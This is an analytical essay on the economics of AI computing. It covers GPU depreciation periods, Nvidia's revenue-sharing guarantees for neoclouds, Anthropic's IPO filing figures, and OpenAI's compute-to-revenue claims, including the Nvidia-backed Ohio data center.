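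The choice of depreciation period greatly affects reported profit. If CoreWeave depreciated everything over four years instead of six, its depreciation in the June quarter would have been about $700 million higher, and its operating loss would have grown from $49 million to about $750 million, with no change in cash. A longer period also leaves more of the cost on the books, which the company would have to write off if the equipment stopped earning money early.

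Michael Burry, an investor who was betting against Nvidia, argued in November 2025 that the large technology companies were depreciating their chips and servers too slowly. He said equipment on a two- to three-year product cycle should not be written off over five or six years, and estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia releases new systems about once a year, and each one produces more tokens from the same power. Huang had similarly told a keynote audience in March 2025 that "you couldn't give Hoppers away" once Blackwell was shipping in volume.

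Blackwell shipped in volume, and Hopper rental prices rose. This is a serious problem for Burry's argument. He confuses how often Nvidia releases a chip with how long customers will pay for the old one. An A100 bought in 2020 and still rented out in 2026 has lasted six years, and CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* credits the company's own management software with extending the life of its equipment further.

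But the A100's experience may not repeat, because Nvidia sold relatively few of them by today's standards and they aged during a shortage. A GPU installed in 2026 will have to compete in 2031 with everything Nvidia and its rivals ship in between, including the hundreds of billions of dollars of equipment that Nvidia expects to sell in fiscal 2028 alone. A six-year useful life looks defensible for the chips that CoreWeave bought early, but applying it to the chips CoreWeave is buying now comes close to forecasting that the shortage will last.

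Nvidia replies that its chips are "fungible" and "durable". Huang argued in August that the same system can prepare data, train a model, refine it and run agents, whatever the model's design or size. An owner who loses one kind of work can therefore switch the equipment to another, which is harder with a chip designed for one company's inference. Huang expected this flexibility to keep the investment productive for longer.

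Because GPUs are general-purpose chips, their owner is well protected if a particular customer fails. If a lab goes bankrupt, CoreWeave can rent its GPUs to a bank or another lab the following month, provided that somebody wants them. This flexibility offers less protection against the risk that worries Burry, because a GPU still loses value when a newer chip does the same work for a quarter of the price. It offers no protection if demand for AI computing falls everywhere at once.

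### The revenue-sharing scheme

Lenders usually want a data center to have a tenant before they finance it, preferably one with good credit that signs for the whole site for many years. This works for a neocloud that rents to Microsoft, but not for one that wants to serve hundreds of start-ups and companies on short contracts, even though such customers may pay more.

In the summer of 2026, Nvidia began offering these neoclouds a substitute for the large tenant. *NVIDIA Disrupts Tech Supply Chain With New GPU Revenue Sharing Model* (Sweezy, 2026) names Sharon AI and the Australian company Firmus as early partners. *Nvidia reportedly expands financing push with revenue-sharing model for AI cloud providers* (Chen, 2026) says the plan would also make Nvidia less dependent on hyperscalers.

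Kress explained the scheme on the August call. Nvidia makes a take-or-pay commitment, a promise to pay for part of a planned site whether or not anyone uses that part. This sets a minimum for the site's revenue, and lenders accept the commitment as security for a loan. The neocloud uses the loan and its own money to build the site and buy Nvidia's equipment, then looks for customers. If they pay more than the minimum, Nvidia receives a share of the excess.

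"In this model, we get paid twice," Kress said, once for the hardware and again from the rent. She thought the rent could bring in billions of dollars over the medium to long term. She stressed that Nvidia was not making loans and that independent lenders judged every deal on its merits.

A hypothetical example shows who carries which risk. A neocloud builds a 10-megawatt site for $600 million, of which $400 million goes to Nvidia. The owners put in $200 million and borrow the other $400 million at 8% interest, paying back about $100 million a year for five years. Running costs are $20 million a year. If the site is full, customers pay $200 million a year. Nvidia guarantees 60% of that, or $120 million, and takes a quarter of anything customers pay above that amount.

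| Invented figures, $ million a year | Full | Half full | One-fifth full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent from customers | 200 | 100 | 40 |
| Nvidia's payment to reach the floor | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| Nvidia's share of rent above the floor | −20 | 0 | 0 |
| Running costs | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| Loan payments | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| Left for the owners | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Left without Nvidia's guarantee | 80 | −20 | −80 |

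The lenders receive their $100 million in every case. If the site stays full, the owners collect $300 million over five years on the $200 million they put in. If it stays half empty, they collect nothing and lose their $200 million, apart from whatever the building and old GPUs are still worth. The guarantee protects the owners from default but doesn't give them a return, and it costs them $20 million a year when business is good.

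Nvidia is an unusual guarantor because it has already earned $300 million before overheads from selling the equipment, at a gross margin of 75%. If the site stays half full for five years, Nvidia pays out $100 million and is still $200 million ahead. It loses money overall only if the site is less than about 30% full on average. Nvidia can therefore sensibly offer a guarantee that would be reckless for a bank, much as a car maker can afford to lend to buyers with poor credit.

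But this calculation assumes that the sale depended on the guarantee. Nvidia says it cannot make enough chips for everyone who wants them. If another customer would have bought the same equipment without a guarantee, Nvidia has risked up to $120 million a year for a possible $20 million. The scheme makes more sense as preparation for a time when chips are no longer scarce, since it creates customers who don't design their own chips.

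Nvidia's risk also differs from that of an ordinary insurer, whose customers rarely all make claims at once. If demand for AI computing falls, sites everywhere will lose customers in the same months, and Nvidia will have to pay on many guarantees while its own sales are falling. Nvidia argues that the equipment can be moved to another customer, but that would help little when demand is low everywhere.

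### How much Nvidia has promised

By October 2026 the total had become large enough to worry investors. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* describes Nvidia as something of a central bank for companies that widen the market for its chips. According to Parekh's account of the tally, Nvidia's disclosures for the July quarter showed up to $164.5 billion in guarantees and similar promises for new data centers. Nvidia had also made or agreed to make more than $7 billion of investments in neoclouds. The commitments include promises to buy capacity, as in the revenue-sharing scheme, and to pay landlords if a tenant defaults on its lease.

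The $164.5 billion is the most Nvidia could have to pay, and its likely losses are much smaller. Most tenants will presumably pay their own rent, and some guarantees have conditions. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026), the guarantee behind OpenAI's Ohio campus applies only once financing, land, power and equipment purchases are under way. Nvidia earned $64.9 billion in net profit in its October quarter, so the maximum equals about two and a half quarters of profit at that rate. Nvidia could bear heavy losses on the guarantees as long as its main business stayed healthy.

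Huang called demand for neoclouds "off the charts" that month. But Firmus had just failed to sell its shares on the stock market, and Nvidia was in talks to support it (Dina, *Huang*, 2026). Huang had also told CNBC that neoclouds had difficulty raising capital (EconoTimes, *Nvidia’s Neocloud Deals Link Capacity Purchases to Revenue Sharing*, 2026). He evidently thought neoclouds were a good business and that financing had failed to keep up. Investors who declined to buy Firmus's shares may have believed what he said about demand in 2026 but still doubted what the GPUs would earn in 2030.

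Lenders could want Nvidia's guarantees without thinking AI demand is a bubble. A lender can lose the whole loan if a project fails but earns only interest however well it does, which is why banks also ask for long-term contracts before they finance power plants and office towers. Some lenders are becoming more flexible. In the September quarter, CoreWeave closed a $2.6 billion loan designed for shorter customer contracts.

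The guarantees show that expected demand was not enough security for many of these loans. Nvidia had to add its own promise, and the neoclouds agreed to give up part of their future revenue to get it. This is hard to reconcile with the remark Huang had heard, that a $50 billion data center now returns its investment in less than a year. A lender who believed that would need to trust demand for only about a year, and would have little reason to ask Nvidia for a guarantee lasting several years.

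## Anthropic: fast revenue growth and the cost of computing

CoreWeave and the hyperscalers charge AI labs for computing whether or not the labs make money. Anthropic is one of their largest customers. A group of former OpenAI researchers led by Dario and Daniela Amodei founded it in 2021, and it sells access to a family of models called Claude. In the first nine months of 2026, 79% of its revenue came from customers who pay for what they use, mostly by the token, and the rest came from subscriptions, according to Sacra's investor profile *Anthropic*. Huang's claim that compute is revenue should hold for a company like this if it holds for any.

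Outsiders could first check this in detail on October 26, 2026, when Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing. An amendment on November 2 added results for the quarter ended September 30.

### Revenue and the compute bill

Revenue in that quarter was $17.0 billion, compared with $1.4 billion a year earlier. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that quarter-over-quarter revenue growth slowed from about 144% to about 47%. The company also went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. The table compares these results with compute spending. Some entries are differences between published totals, and the year-earlier compute figure is calculated from the 382% increase given in MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026).

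| $ billion | July–Sept 2025 | Jan–March 2026 | April–June 2026 | July–Sept 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.4 | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 2.0 | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Other operating costs | – | 3.0 | 5.0 | 7.7 |
| Operating result | – | −1.7 | +1.0 | −0.6 |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | $0.68 | $1.40 | $2.08 | $1.72 |

Anthropic's full-year results support Huang's claim about as well as any customer's could. The company spent almost five times as much on compute as a year earlier and took in twelve times as much revenue. Its revenue per dollar spent on compute rose from 68 cents to $1.72.

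The latest quarter looks worse. Between the first and second quarters, compute spending rose by $2.2 billion and revenue by $6.8 billion, or more than $3 of added revenue for each added dollar of compute. Between the second and third, spending rose by $4.3 billion and revenue by $5.4 billion, or only about $1.25 for each added dollar, before staff costs.

Anthropic blamed the operating loss mainly on compute bought under short-term commitments, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts. It spent $5 billion on this short-term compute, about half of the quarter's compute bill. The company did not publish the size of the premium, but 50% would be enough to explain the fall in revenue per dollar of compute. In that case, the same compute at long-term prices would have cost $1.7 billion less, bringing revenue per dollar of compute back to $2.07,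 almost exactly the second quarter's figure.

So the price of compute may explain more of the drop in the ratio than how well Anthropic used it. That is still a problem for Huang's slogan, because the rising rents that help CoreWeave are a cost to Anthropic.

The other large item was a $2 billion non-cash charge for a program that matches employees' donations. Excluding this charge and share-based pay, Anthropic's operating margin was 15%, down from 19% the quarter before, though its adjusted operating profit rose slightly to about $2.5 billion. Paying employees in shares dilutes the other shareholders, so a fair measure of the quarter's result lies between the adjusted profit and the reported loss.

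### The $23.3 billion net loss

Headlines about the filing often led with a much larger number, Anthropic's net loss. It was $23.3 billion for the quarter, and Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) put it at $104 billion for the first nine months. These losses have very little to do with the cost of producing tokens.

Anthropic has raised money through convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. If an investor pays $100 for a note that converts into $100 worth of shares, and the shares then triple in value, the company owes the investor $300 worth of shares. It has to report a $200 loss even though it has paid out nothing. A company with such notes therefore reports bigger losses as investors value it more highly. Changes in the value of these notes and similar instruments made up $21.9 billion of the quarter's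 net loss and $94.3 billion of the nine-month loss.

Anthropic's finances look better in cash terms. Its operations brought in $6.6 billion over the nine months, compared with an outflow of $2 billion a year earlier. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the company profitable on these grounds and notes that it had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. MarketWatch reports that Anthropic made an operating profit in only one of its last seven quarters. Both descriptions are accurate, but the cash figure makes Anthropic look stronger because other companies buy its data centers. It spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Amazon and Alphabet, whose free cash flow has turned negative,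 spend that much in a day or so.

### Serving customers and building models

Anthropic earns its money from inference, but it also needs compute for research and development, which covers experiments as well as training. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that most of the $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to research and development, and that an estimated share of less than a third went to serving customers. Taking a third as the upper limit gives this division of the first half's revenue:

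| First half of 2026 | $ billion | Cents per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 16.3 | 100 |
| Compute for serving customers | at most 3.0 | at most 18 |
| Other compute, mostly research | at least 6.0 | at least 37 |
| All other operating costs | 8.0 | 49 |
| Operating loss | 0.7 | 4 |

Anthropic spends at most 18 cents on compute to produce tokens that bring in a dollar of revenue. Huang was therefore probably right that the labs' tokens are profitable, in the sense that they sell for more than the compute used to produce them. Overall, though, Anthropic lost 4 cents per dollar of revenue. If its other spending had stayed at the first half's level, it would have broken even with about 5% more revenue.

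Anthropic's gross margin would be lower than the 82 cents left over, because it also subtracts costs such as customer support. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), written in June before the prospectus was public, estimated a gross margin of about 44% for the second quarter. That is much closer to the 52 cents Anthropic had left that quarter after paying for all its compute, including research. PitchBook probably could not tell how much of the compute went to research, and if so, its estimate is too low.

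Whether to count research as a cost of selling tokens is harder to settle. One argument for leaving it out is that training is an investment. Anthropic pays to train a model once and then sells its output for months, and a model with twice as many users doesn't cost twice as much to train. If so, revenue should have outgrown the cost of research in the third quarter. Revenue rose by 47%, far more than the 5% needed, but the company still lost money because compute and other costs rose even faster.

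The case for counting training costs is that customers quickly move to whichever model is best. Mowshowitz attributes the slower growth in the third quarter mainly to rivals' models, after seeing users complain about several versions of Claude while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. Sacra cites Spellbook, a legal software company that moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market. A lab that stopped training would report high margins for a few months and then have little to sell. I find this view more convincing, at least while models go out of date this fast. On this view, Anthropic has to buy at least three dollars of compute to sell the output of one dollar's worth.

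### Did a shortage of compute hold back sales?

Huang said in February that Anthropic was "severely capacity constrained". If so, more compute would have meant more revenue. The best evidence that it was constrained is the $5 billion of short-term compute, since Anthropic would have had little reason to pay a premium for it if its existing chips were idle.

Some signs also appeared before the third quarter. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* mentions new usage limits that frustrated many customers. *The Case for Public Capital*, a secondhand summary of remarks by Daniela Amodei, describes a deliberate policy of keeping compute slightly below demand rather than risk paying for unused capacity. If the summary is accurate, Anthropic chose to give up some revenue to avoid the risk that CoreWeave takes.

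The usage limits are ambiguous evidence of a computing shortage. Subscribers pay a fixed monthly price, so a heavy user can cost more than the subscription brings in, and a company with spare chips could still have reason to set limits. Forrester itself discusses the limits in connection with subsidized prices. The limits also matter less for customers who pay by the token, who provide most of the revenue. The prospectus warns investors that Anthropic depends on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute", as quoted by Forlini (2026) in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, but this describes what could happen and doesn't show that Anthropic turned anyone away.

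A simple shortage does not easily explain the third quarter. Compute spending rose 78%, more than in the second quarter, while revenue growth fell to a third of its previous rate. Some of the added money went to higher prices and some presumably to research, so the capacity available to customers grew by less than 78%. Anthropic also cut its prices, and it estimated that reductions on new models and contractual discounts lowered revenue by about $600 million from one quarter to the next. CoreWeave, which has more demand than its GPUs can meet, was raising its prices in the same months. A lab with the same shortage would normally raise its prices too, unless its new models were so much cheaper to run that it could serve everyone at the lower price.

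Nolan suggests that competitors' price cuts may have forced Anthropic to act, and Mowshowitz adds that demand may be seasonally weak in the summer. I think Anthropic probably lost sales for lack of compute in the first half of the year, when revenue was growing faster than anyone could build data centers, and that by the third quarter competition mattered at least as much. Adding chips eases the compute shortage, but it helps Anthropic compete only indirectly, if research on those chips leads to a better model.

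### Revenue per gigawatt

Anthropic's revenue per gigawatt would directly test Huang's model of an AI factory, but calculating it requires a figure for the capacity Anthropic uses now, and the known figures are for future capacity. Those figures also don't establish what Anthropic pays per gigawatt. InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude* lists a ten-year commitment to Amazon of more than $100 billion for up to 5 gigawatts. That would be about $2 billion a year per gigawatt, far below the cost of owning any such site, so the dollar figure must be a minimum, the capacity a maximum, or both.

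Anthropic's revenue per gigawatt can be roughly estimated from its spending on compute. A gigawatt of recent Nvidia equipment has to earn its owner roughly $10 billion to $15 billion a year. If Anthropic pays rents in that range, its compute bill of $39 billion a year, at the third quarter's rate, would cover between 2.6 and 3.9 gigawatts, and its revenue would be between $17 billion and $26 billion per gigawatt. The true figure could easily lie outside this range. Chips from Google and Amazon may be cheaper to rent than Nvidia's, which would mean more gigawatts and less revenue from each, while the expensive short-term contracts would have the opposite effect.

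Anthropic's revenue per gigawatt is a little below the $30 billion that Huang promised for Blackwell in his March slide. But Huang assumed that the whole site produces tokens for sale, while at most a third of Anthropic's compute serves customers. If only that share is counted, the same method gives at least $55 billion per gigawatt for the first half of the year. Huang's Blackwell figure therefore looks fairly reasonable for a leading lab's inference, and perhaps even low.

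Anthropic's list prices are also high. Its Opus 5.5 model costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. With eight input tokens for each output token, as in CoreWeave's test of Vera Rubin, a customer pays a total of $52 per million output tokens, more than the $45 of Nvidia's "premium" tier. The same calculation gives $130 for Fable 5.1, not far below the $150 "ultra" tier that seemed improbable. Customers pay less in practice, because Anthropic charges less for input that a model has already read, and an agent constantly rereads the same files. Even so, some buyers evidently pay prices that looked like salesmanship on Huang's slide. It is less clear whether they would fill a large part of the world's data centers at those prices.

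### $895 billion of commitments

By the November 2 filing, Anthropic had committed to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. It expects to pay $69.8 billion of this in the twelve months to September 2027 and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, with nearly all of the rest due by 2045.

The first year is the most demanding relative to the company's present size. If revenue stayed at the third quarter's level, Anthropic would take in $67.8 billion over those twelve months, which is less than the committed payments alone. The table shows what different rates of growth would bring:

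| Revenue growth per quarter | Revenue, Oct 2026 – Sept 2027 ($ billion) | Revenue per dollar of committed spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68 | $0.97 |
| 10% | 87 | $1.24 |
| 24% | 120 | $1.71 |
| 47%, as in the third quarter | 195 | $2.79 |

Anthropic's revenue has to grow by about 24% every quarter to keep the third quarter's ratio of revenue to compute. It has to grow by about 13% to cover the commitments and the company's other costs, excluding the donation charge and assuming those other costs stop growing. Sacra estimates that annualized revenue rose 23% in three months, from $65 billion in July to $80 billion in October. Anthropic therefore seems to be growing at about the rate its contracts require. It may also buy more compute than it has committed to, which would require faster growth.

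After September 2027 the requirement becomes easier to meet, unless Anthropic signs more contracts, which it almost certainly will. The payments due from then until the end of 2030 average about $116 billion a year. At the third quarter's ratio, Anthropic would need average revenue of $200 billion a year, three times the current rate. Shareholders need more than that, since PitchBook calculated in June that a valuation of $965 billion required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. By November, Anthropic was reportedly seeking a valuation of at least $1.5 trillion.

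In its prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that it does not expect growth to continue at comparable rates and "cannot assure you that it will continue to grow at all". Its customers have committed to very little in advance. Anthropic's backlog was $13.8 billion at the end of September, less than one quarter's sales and about 1.5% of what it has promised its suppliers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, draws attention to this mismatch between what Anthropic owes and what its customers, who can leave at any time, have promised. A hyperscaler with a backlog of $500 billion has signed contracts with its tenants, including Anthropic, while Anthropic relies mostly on its customers continuing to buy.

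So far, existing customers have increased their spending to about nine times what it was a year earlier. The five largest customers brought in about a quarter of revenue, though none accounted for more than a tenth. But no contract committed customers to this usage, so they could also reduce it.

Anthropic is better protected than its total of $895 billion in commitments suggests. 吕 (2026), in *Anthropic更新招股书*, reports that about $213.8 billion of it is subject to termination rights or to conditions, such as a partner obtaining financing or a site being ready. Most of the rest is firm. Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, described $518 billion of compute in an earlier draft as largely impossible to cancel. Anthropic also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, enough to cover the first year's commitments twice.

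In its stock-market listing, Anthropic offered 801 million new shares at an expected $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Bercea's *Anthropic IPO* gives a final price of $83 and a first day of trading on November 19. At that price, the new shares would have raised about $67 billion before fees, slightly less than one year of committed payments.

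The conditions protect Anthropic from paying for sites that nobody builds but can also leave it without compute. 吕 reports Anthropic's warning that some partners depend on outside lenders, and that their capacity could arrive late, shrink or cost more if credit tightens. This is plausible, given what lenders were asking of CoreWeave in November. Anthropic would then have to rent at short notice again, at the prices that produced the third-quarter loss.

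To avoid those prices, Anthropic is pursuing a plan called Anthropic Direct, under which partners secure land, power and buildings and Anthropic leases dedicated computing from them. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years, excluding interest, and lists potential financing of $42 billion from the chip company Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. All three also supply Anthropic with chips or computing, so Nvidia is not the only supplier helping customers finance their purchases. Jay Goldberg of Seaport Research, quoted by MarketWatch, thought Anthropic had used capital efficiently but that taking more direct control of its computing would test this.

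### Google's and Amazon's chips

Much of the compute behind Anthropic's revenue doesn't come from Nvidia. Anthropic runs Claude on Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. It has not published how much of its compute each provides, but its commitments give some idea. Most of the figures below come from a draft of the prospectus, as listed by Parekh, and the SpaceX figure comes from Forlini.

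| Supplier | Commitment ($ billion) | Main chips |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | more than 160 | Google TPUs |
| Google Cloud | 111 | Probably TPUs |
| Amazon Web Services | 110 | Trainium |
| SpaceX | up to 120.5 | Nvidia GPUs |
| Nscale and Lambda, two neoclouds | up to 86 | Probably Nvidia GPUs |
| Microsoft | 31 | Probably Nvidia GPUs |

On this count, about $380 billion goes to suppliers that mainly use Google's or Amazon's chips and up to $240 billion to those that mainly use Nvidia's. The split is approximate, since Google and Amazon also rent out Nvidia GPUs, and the totals have changed since the draft. Even so, the split means that Anthropic's results support "compute is revenue" in general but only partly support Nvidia's version of it.

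Nvidia can cite the SpaceX deals in its defense. InterCapital had listed that commitment at up to $45 billion, and further agreements between May and October 2026 raised it to $120.5 billion. Despite Anthropic's close ties to Google and Amazon, Nvidia GPUs were what was available when it needed a lot of compute quickly. Google and Amazon are investors in Anthropic but also compete with it, and they may put their own needs first.

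But Huang argues that a company's revenue depends on choosing the right architecture, while Anthropic has worked for years to avoid having to choose one. Forlini describes software that assigns each job to the chips and cloud that suit it best, which keeps costs down and makes Anthropic less dependent on any one supplier. Anthropic, the world's fastest-growing seller of tokens, apparently considers Nvidia's chips useful but replaceable for much of its work.

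## OpenAI: data centers that Nvidia helps to finance

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI has published how many gigawatts it runs on. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar (2026), compared three years of capacity with three years of revenue and concluded that the company's ability to serve customers "directly tracks available compute". OpenAI, an Nvidia customer, made Huang's claim a month before he told analysts that "compute equals revenues".

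| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity (gigawatts) | 0.2 | 0.6 | about 1.9 |
| Annualized revenue ($ billion) | 2 | 6 | more than 20 |
| Revenue per gigawatt ($ billion) | 10 | 10 | about 10.5 |

Annualized revenue is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so a fast-growing company's actual revenue for the year is lower. The early capacity figures are also heavily rounded. If 0.2 gigawatts is rounded from a figure between 0.15 and 0.25, revenue per gigawatt in 2023 was between $8 billion and $13 billion.

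Even so, OpenAI's revenue per gigawatt seems to have barely changed in three years, although Nvidia's chips improved a great deal. This counts against Huang's efficiency argument. OpenAI must have used the gains in other ways, perhaps for larger models, research, lower prices and free ChatGPT users. Its revenue per gigawatt is also low. By the earlier estimate, a gigawatt of Blackwell has to earn $10.2 billion in its first year to cover the owner's costs. If OpenAI paid rents in that range, compute would have used up nearly all its revenue.

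For 2026, Sacra's *OpenAI* gives revenue of $5.7 billion in the first quarter and $6.7 billion in the second, and an annualized rate of $40 billion in July. The July rate is roughly 50% higher than the second quarter's, which works out at about $27 billion a year, so either sales jumped in the summer or the two figures count different things. Friar's capacity series ends in 2025, but at $10.5 billion per gigawatt, annual revenue of $40 billion would correspond to 3.8 gigawatts, twice the 2025 capacity. If OpenAI was running on less than that in July, its revenue per gigawatt had finally risen.

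### Does compute bring in revenue, or revenue pay for compute?

If OpenAI had customers waiting, each new data center would have let it sell more. But OpenAI may also have sold more, attracted investors as a result, and spent the revenue and investment on compute. In the same post, Friar describes both directions as a flywheel in which compute leads to better models, better models bring in users and revenue, and "revenue funds the next wave of compute".

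The same table could arise even if compute did nothing for sales. Suppose a lab's product becomes popular and its annual revenue grows from $2 billion to $6 billion to $20 billion. Each year the lab spends as much as it takes in on renting compute, at $10 billion per gigawatt. Its capacity would then be 0.2, 0.6 and 2 gigawatts, almost exactly OpenAI's figures, even though it might have sold just as much with half the chips.

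A good new model can also raise both compute and revenue, since it attracts investors and paying customers in the same months. OpenAI also orders capacity years ahead based on sales forecasts, so if the forecasts are roughly right, the chips arrive at about the same time as the customers. Finally, there are only three yearly figures to compare, and almost any two quantities that triple every year will seem to track each other.

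Friar firmly believes that more compute would have brought in customers and revenue faster. This is plausible for a company whose suppliers were short of chips, but the series can't confirm it. She also concedes that "At times, capacity leads usage", so OpenAI has sometimes had more compute than its users needed. Chips added at such a time raise costs but bring in no revenue until usage catches up.

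Accidental delays in opening data centers would give better evidence of whether compute limits sales. A storm or a missing electrical transformer may delay a site by four months without affecting how many people want ChatGPT. If sales growth slows during those months and jumps when the site opens, then compute was holding sales back. Microsoft's September quarter was a small test of this kind, and Azure beat forecasts even though some capacity arrived late. No one can run this test on OpenAI unless it publishes monthly figures.

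Comparing the two labs also shows that compute and revenue can be only loosely linked. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew by about 144% while OpenAI's grew by 18%. Anthropic's revenue per gigawatt in the third quarter was probably between $17 billion and $26 billion, which is at least about twice OpenAI's figure for 2025. The dates differ and the Anthropic estimate is rough, but a gap that large probably reflects what each company does with its chips. Anthropic sells mostly to customers who pay for what they use, while OpenAI also runs a large free service that it hopes to fund with advertising and commerce.

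### Who pays for the Ohio site

OpenAI's future capacity depends partly on Nvidia's credit. On August 17, 2026, the two companies announced a campus called PORTS-Pike with SB Energy, a developer owned by the Japanese investment group SoftBank. The site, in Pike County, Ohio, includes a former uranium-enrichment plant. Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026) describes plans for 8 gigawatts of computing and 10 gigawatts of new generation. Nvidia is supporting the first 4.25 gigawatts of computing and has an option on the rest.

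OpenAI (2026) expects the first 800 megawatts in 2028, mostly on existing power lines, and construction to last until 2032. It starts paying rent only as each part of the site becomes available. NVIDIA (2026) lists what the developer and Nvidia contribute, and the division of ownership and risk looks roughly like this:

| Party | What it puts in | What it owns | What it could lose if OpenAI stops paying |
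|---|---|---|---|
| SB Energy and its lenders | Buildings, power plants and at least $4.2 billion of grid work, partly with SoftBank | The data centers | Any rent that neither Nvidia nor a new tenant replaces |
| OpenAI | Rent for 20 years | A lease, and shares in SB Energy | The site, and whatever it then owes Nvidia |
| Nvidia | Guarantees of up to $105 billion, and $1.5 billion for shares in SB Energy | Shares in SB Energy and OpenAI | Up to $105 billion, much of its investment, and later chip sales |

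The tenant will be an affiliate of OpenAI, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA, SB Energy Partner for 8 GW AI Data Center Campus*. The amount the landlord could recover from OpenAI itself would therefore depend on what OpenAI has promised.

Nvidia guarantees the value of the buildings, which is a narrower commitment than guaranteeing OpenAI's rent. The State of AI, a website that examined Nvidia's filing, describes several "residual value guaranties" with a combined limit of $105 billion. Under each one, Nvidia promises that a building will still be worth a set amount if the tenant leaves. Suppose that amount is $20 billion and OpenAI leaves. If SB Energy can find only a tenant whose rent makes the building worth $14 billion, Nvidia pays the $6 billion difference. The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI’s rent. It is backing the buildings* compares this to a car lease and reports that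 OpenAI has agreed to repay anything Nvidia pays out.

The headline of that article is slightly overstated. In *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*, a Q&A about the deal, Nvidia says its support covers "defined portions of lease and power payments" and a residual value. OpenAI's promise to repay is also weaker than it sounds. OpenAI can reimburse Nvidia if it leaves for a cheaper site, but if it leaves because it has run out of money, Nvidia will be one creditor among many.

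The guarantee takes effect in phases as buildings open between 2028 and 2030, and Nvidia expects its exposure to shrink as OpenAI pays its rent. Before a building opens, SB Energy and its lenders bear most of the risk of delays and overruns.

### The cost of filling it with chips

Huang's figures on the August call imply that everything in a data center that Nvidia doesn't sell costs about $20 billion per gigawatt. For 4.25 gigawatts that comes to $85 billion, so a limit of $105 billion could cover all of that and more. The limit may be higher because the guarantee also covers power and transmission, as The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap for 4.25 GW Ohio Data Center* reports.

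But the site is the cheaper part. On the assumptions used earlier for a one-gigawatt Vera Rubin data center, the annual costs in Ohio would be:

| First full year, 4.25 gigawatts | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Site and electricity, including the cost of capital | 13.6 |
| Nvidia equipment, including the cost of capital | 47.6 |
| Total | 61.2 |

The total is about one and a half times OpenAI's annualized revenue in July. OpenAI has until around 2030 to raise its revenue to that level, and at its recent growth rate it could easily do so. It would still have to find someone to pay for the chips at the start. NVIDIA expects each generation of equipment at the site to consist of about 1.5 million GPUs and to bring NVIDIA $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue. The guarantee covers land, power and buildings, but not this equipment.

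That revenue explains why Nvidia took the risk. At the gross margin of about 72% that Kress forecast for fiscal 2028, one generation of chips would earn Nvidia $108 billion to $144 billion in gross profit, more than the most it could lose on the guarantee. If OpenAI replaced its equipment every five years, Nvidia would sell it four generations over the 20-year lease, for $600 billion to $800 billion in revenue. As with the neocloud guarantees, the deal makes most sense if chips are no longer scarce by the time the site opens.

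The deal also allows only Nvidia's systems at PORTS-Pike, which keeps out competitors' chips as well as Jalapeño, the chip OpenAI is designing. On the August call, Vivek Arya asked Huang why Nvidia invests so heavily in labs that are developing alternatives to its products. Huang said he had "100% confidence" the labs would remain customers. His only regret, according to NVIDIA's transcript, was not having invested "more and sooner". If OpenAI were certain to remain a customer, though, Nvidia would not need to shut out other suppliers, so I suspect the exclusivity was worth a lot to Nvidia.

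The announced totals in these deals have often differed from what was signed. In 2025 Nvidia planned to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, but Fortune's *Nvidia CFO admits the $100 billion OpenAI megadeal ‘still’ isn’t* (2025) reported that Kress acknowledged in December that the companies still had not signed. In July 2026 newspapers reported that Nvidia was considering a $250 billion guarantee for the Ohio site. The signed guarantee was less than half that, though it covers only about half of the campus. If Nvidia extended its support to all 8 gigawatts on the same terms, the guarantee's limit would be close to $200 billion.

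This is a reason for caution about Nvidia's larger total. Nvidia counts about 12 gigawatts of "existing and planned commitments" from OpenAI, which could become 16 if Nvidia takes up its option in Ohio, and values the opportunity at roughly $600 billion through 2030. That is $50 billion per gigawatt if the total is 12 gigawatts, well above Vera Rubin's $40 billion, and $37.5 billion if it is 16. So Nvidia seems to assume either that OpenAI will expand further or that Nvidia's equipment will keep getting more expensive per gigawatt. Some of the 12 gigawatts is also only planned and may not be built.

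### Nvidia's support for other labs

The Ohio arrangement is the largest of several ways Nvidia helps labs buy compute. Besides its investments of nearly $50 billion, Nvidia will provide credit support for nearly 2 gigawatts of capacity at another lab, which Kress didn't name. She said this lab had secured substantial Nvidia capacity without such help.

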